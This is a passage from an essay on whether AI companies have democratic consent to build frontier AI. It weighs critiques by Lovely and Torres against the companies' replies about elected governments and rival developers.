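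Lovely also objects to the timing. In a CBS interview, Amodei said he could imagine a combination of democratically elected governments exercising some kind of joint oversight, which would be "the work of years". He has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both predictions are right, the oversight will come too late to decide whether to build such AI. Amodei has since proposed a faster approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month as Lovely's article, which is to give governments the power to block risky training. That would give elected governments real control, though Anthropic would continue developing AI in the meantime.

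Lovely is right that nobody voted for this, but his claim that nobody would vote for it is less certain. The polls show much more support for slowing down than for giving up, and voters might accept a project that promised to cure common diseases. His prediction is more plausible for the question he puts to Amodei, which is whether Americans would choose to build a technology designed to replace their labour.

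In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". The companies have neither each person's consent nor a majority's approval, so the charge holds whichever Torres means. A referendum could supply only the majority's approval.

OpenAI's Sam Altman once made the same complaint about himself. In 2016 he told the New Yorker that if he were not involved, he would ask why such people "get to decide what happens to me" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). He was explaining that OpenAI planned to let people across much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, which it has not created.

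### What the companies can say in reply

The companies' best answer is that elected governments could have stopped them but chose disclosure rules and testing instead. Societies do not usually hold a referendum before a firm develops a new product. They elect governments, which can forbid it. Several company leaders have publicly warned of the danger, so governments have had the chance to act. The companies can also argue that if one of them stopped anyway, a less careful rival would take its place. Even Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt, say that developers who worry about catastrophe face a "collective action problem".

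The point about rivals is a serious reason for a company to keep working while it argues for regulation. But it would be just as strong if there were no elections, so it cannot show that voters have agreed. To justify imposing the risk, it must pass the same test as a government's claim of self-defence.

The point about elected governments does concern democracy, but it would be more convincing if companies had let those governments decide on their own. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 1047. Firms are entitled to argue against a bill, but they can't then treat its defeat as the public's independent decision. Ortutay and Sanders report that some company leaders have also undercut the argument by calling for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up. This implies that the government has not yet made the decision those leaders would need to rely on.
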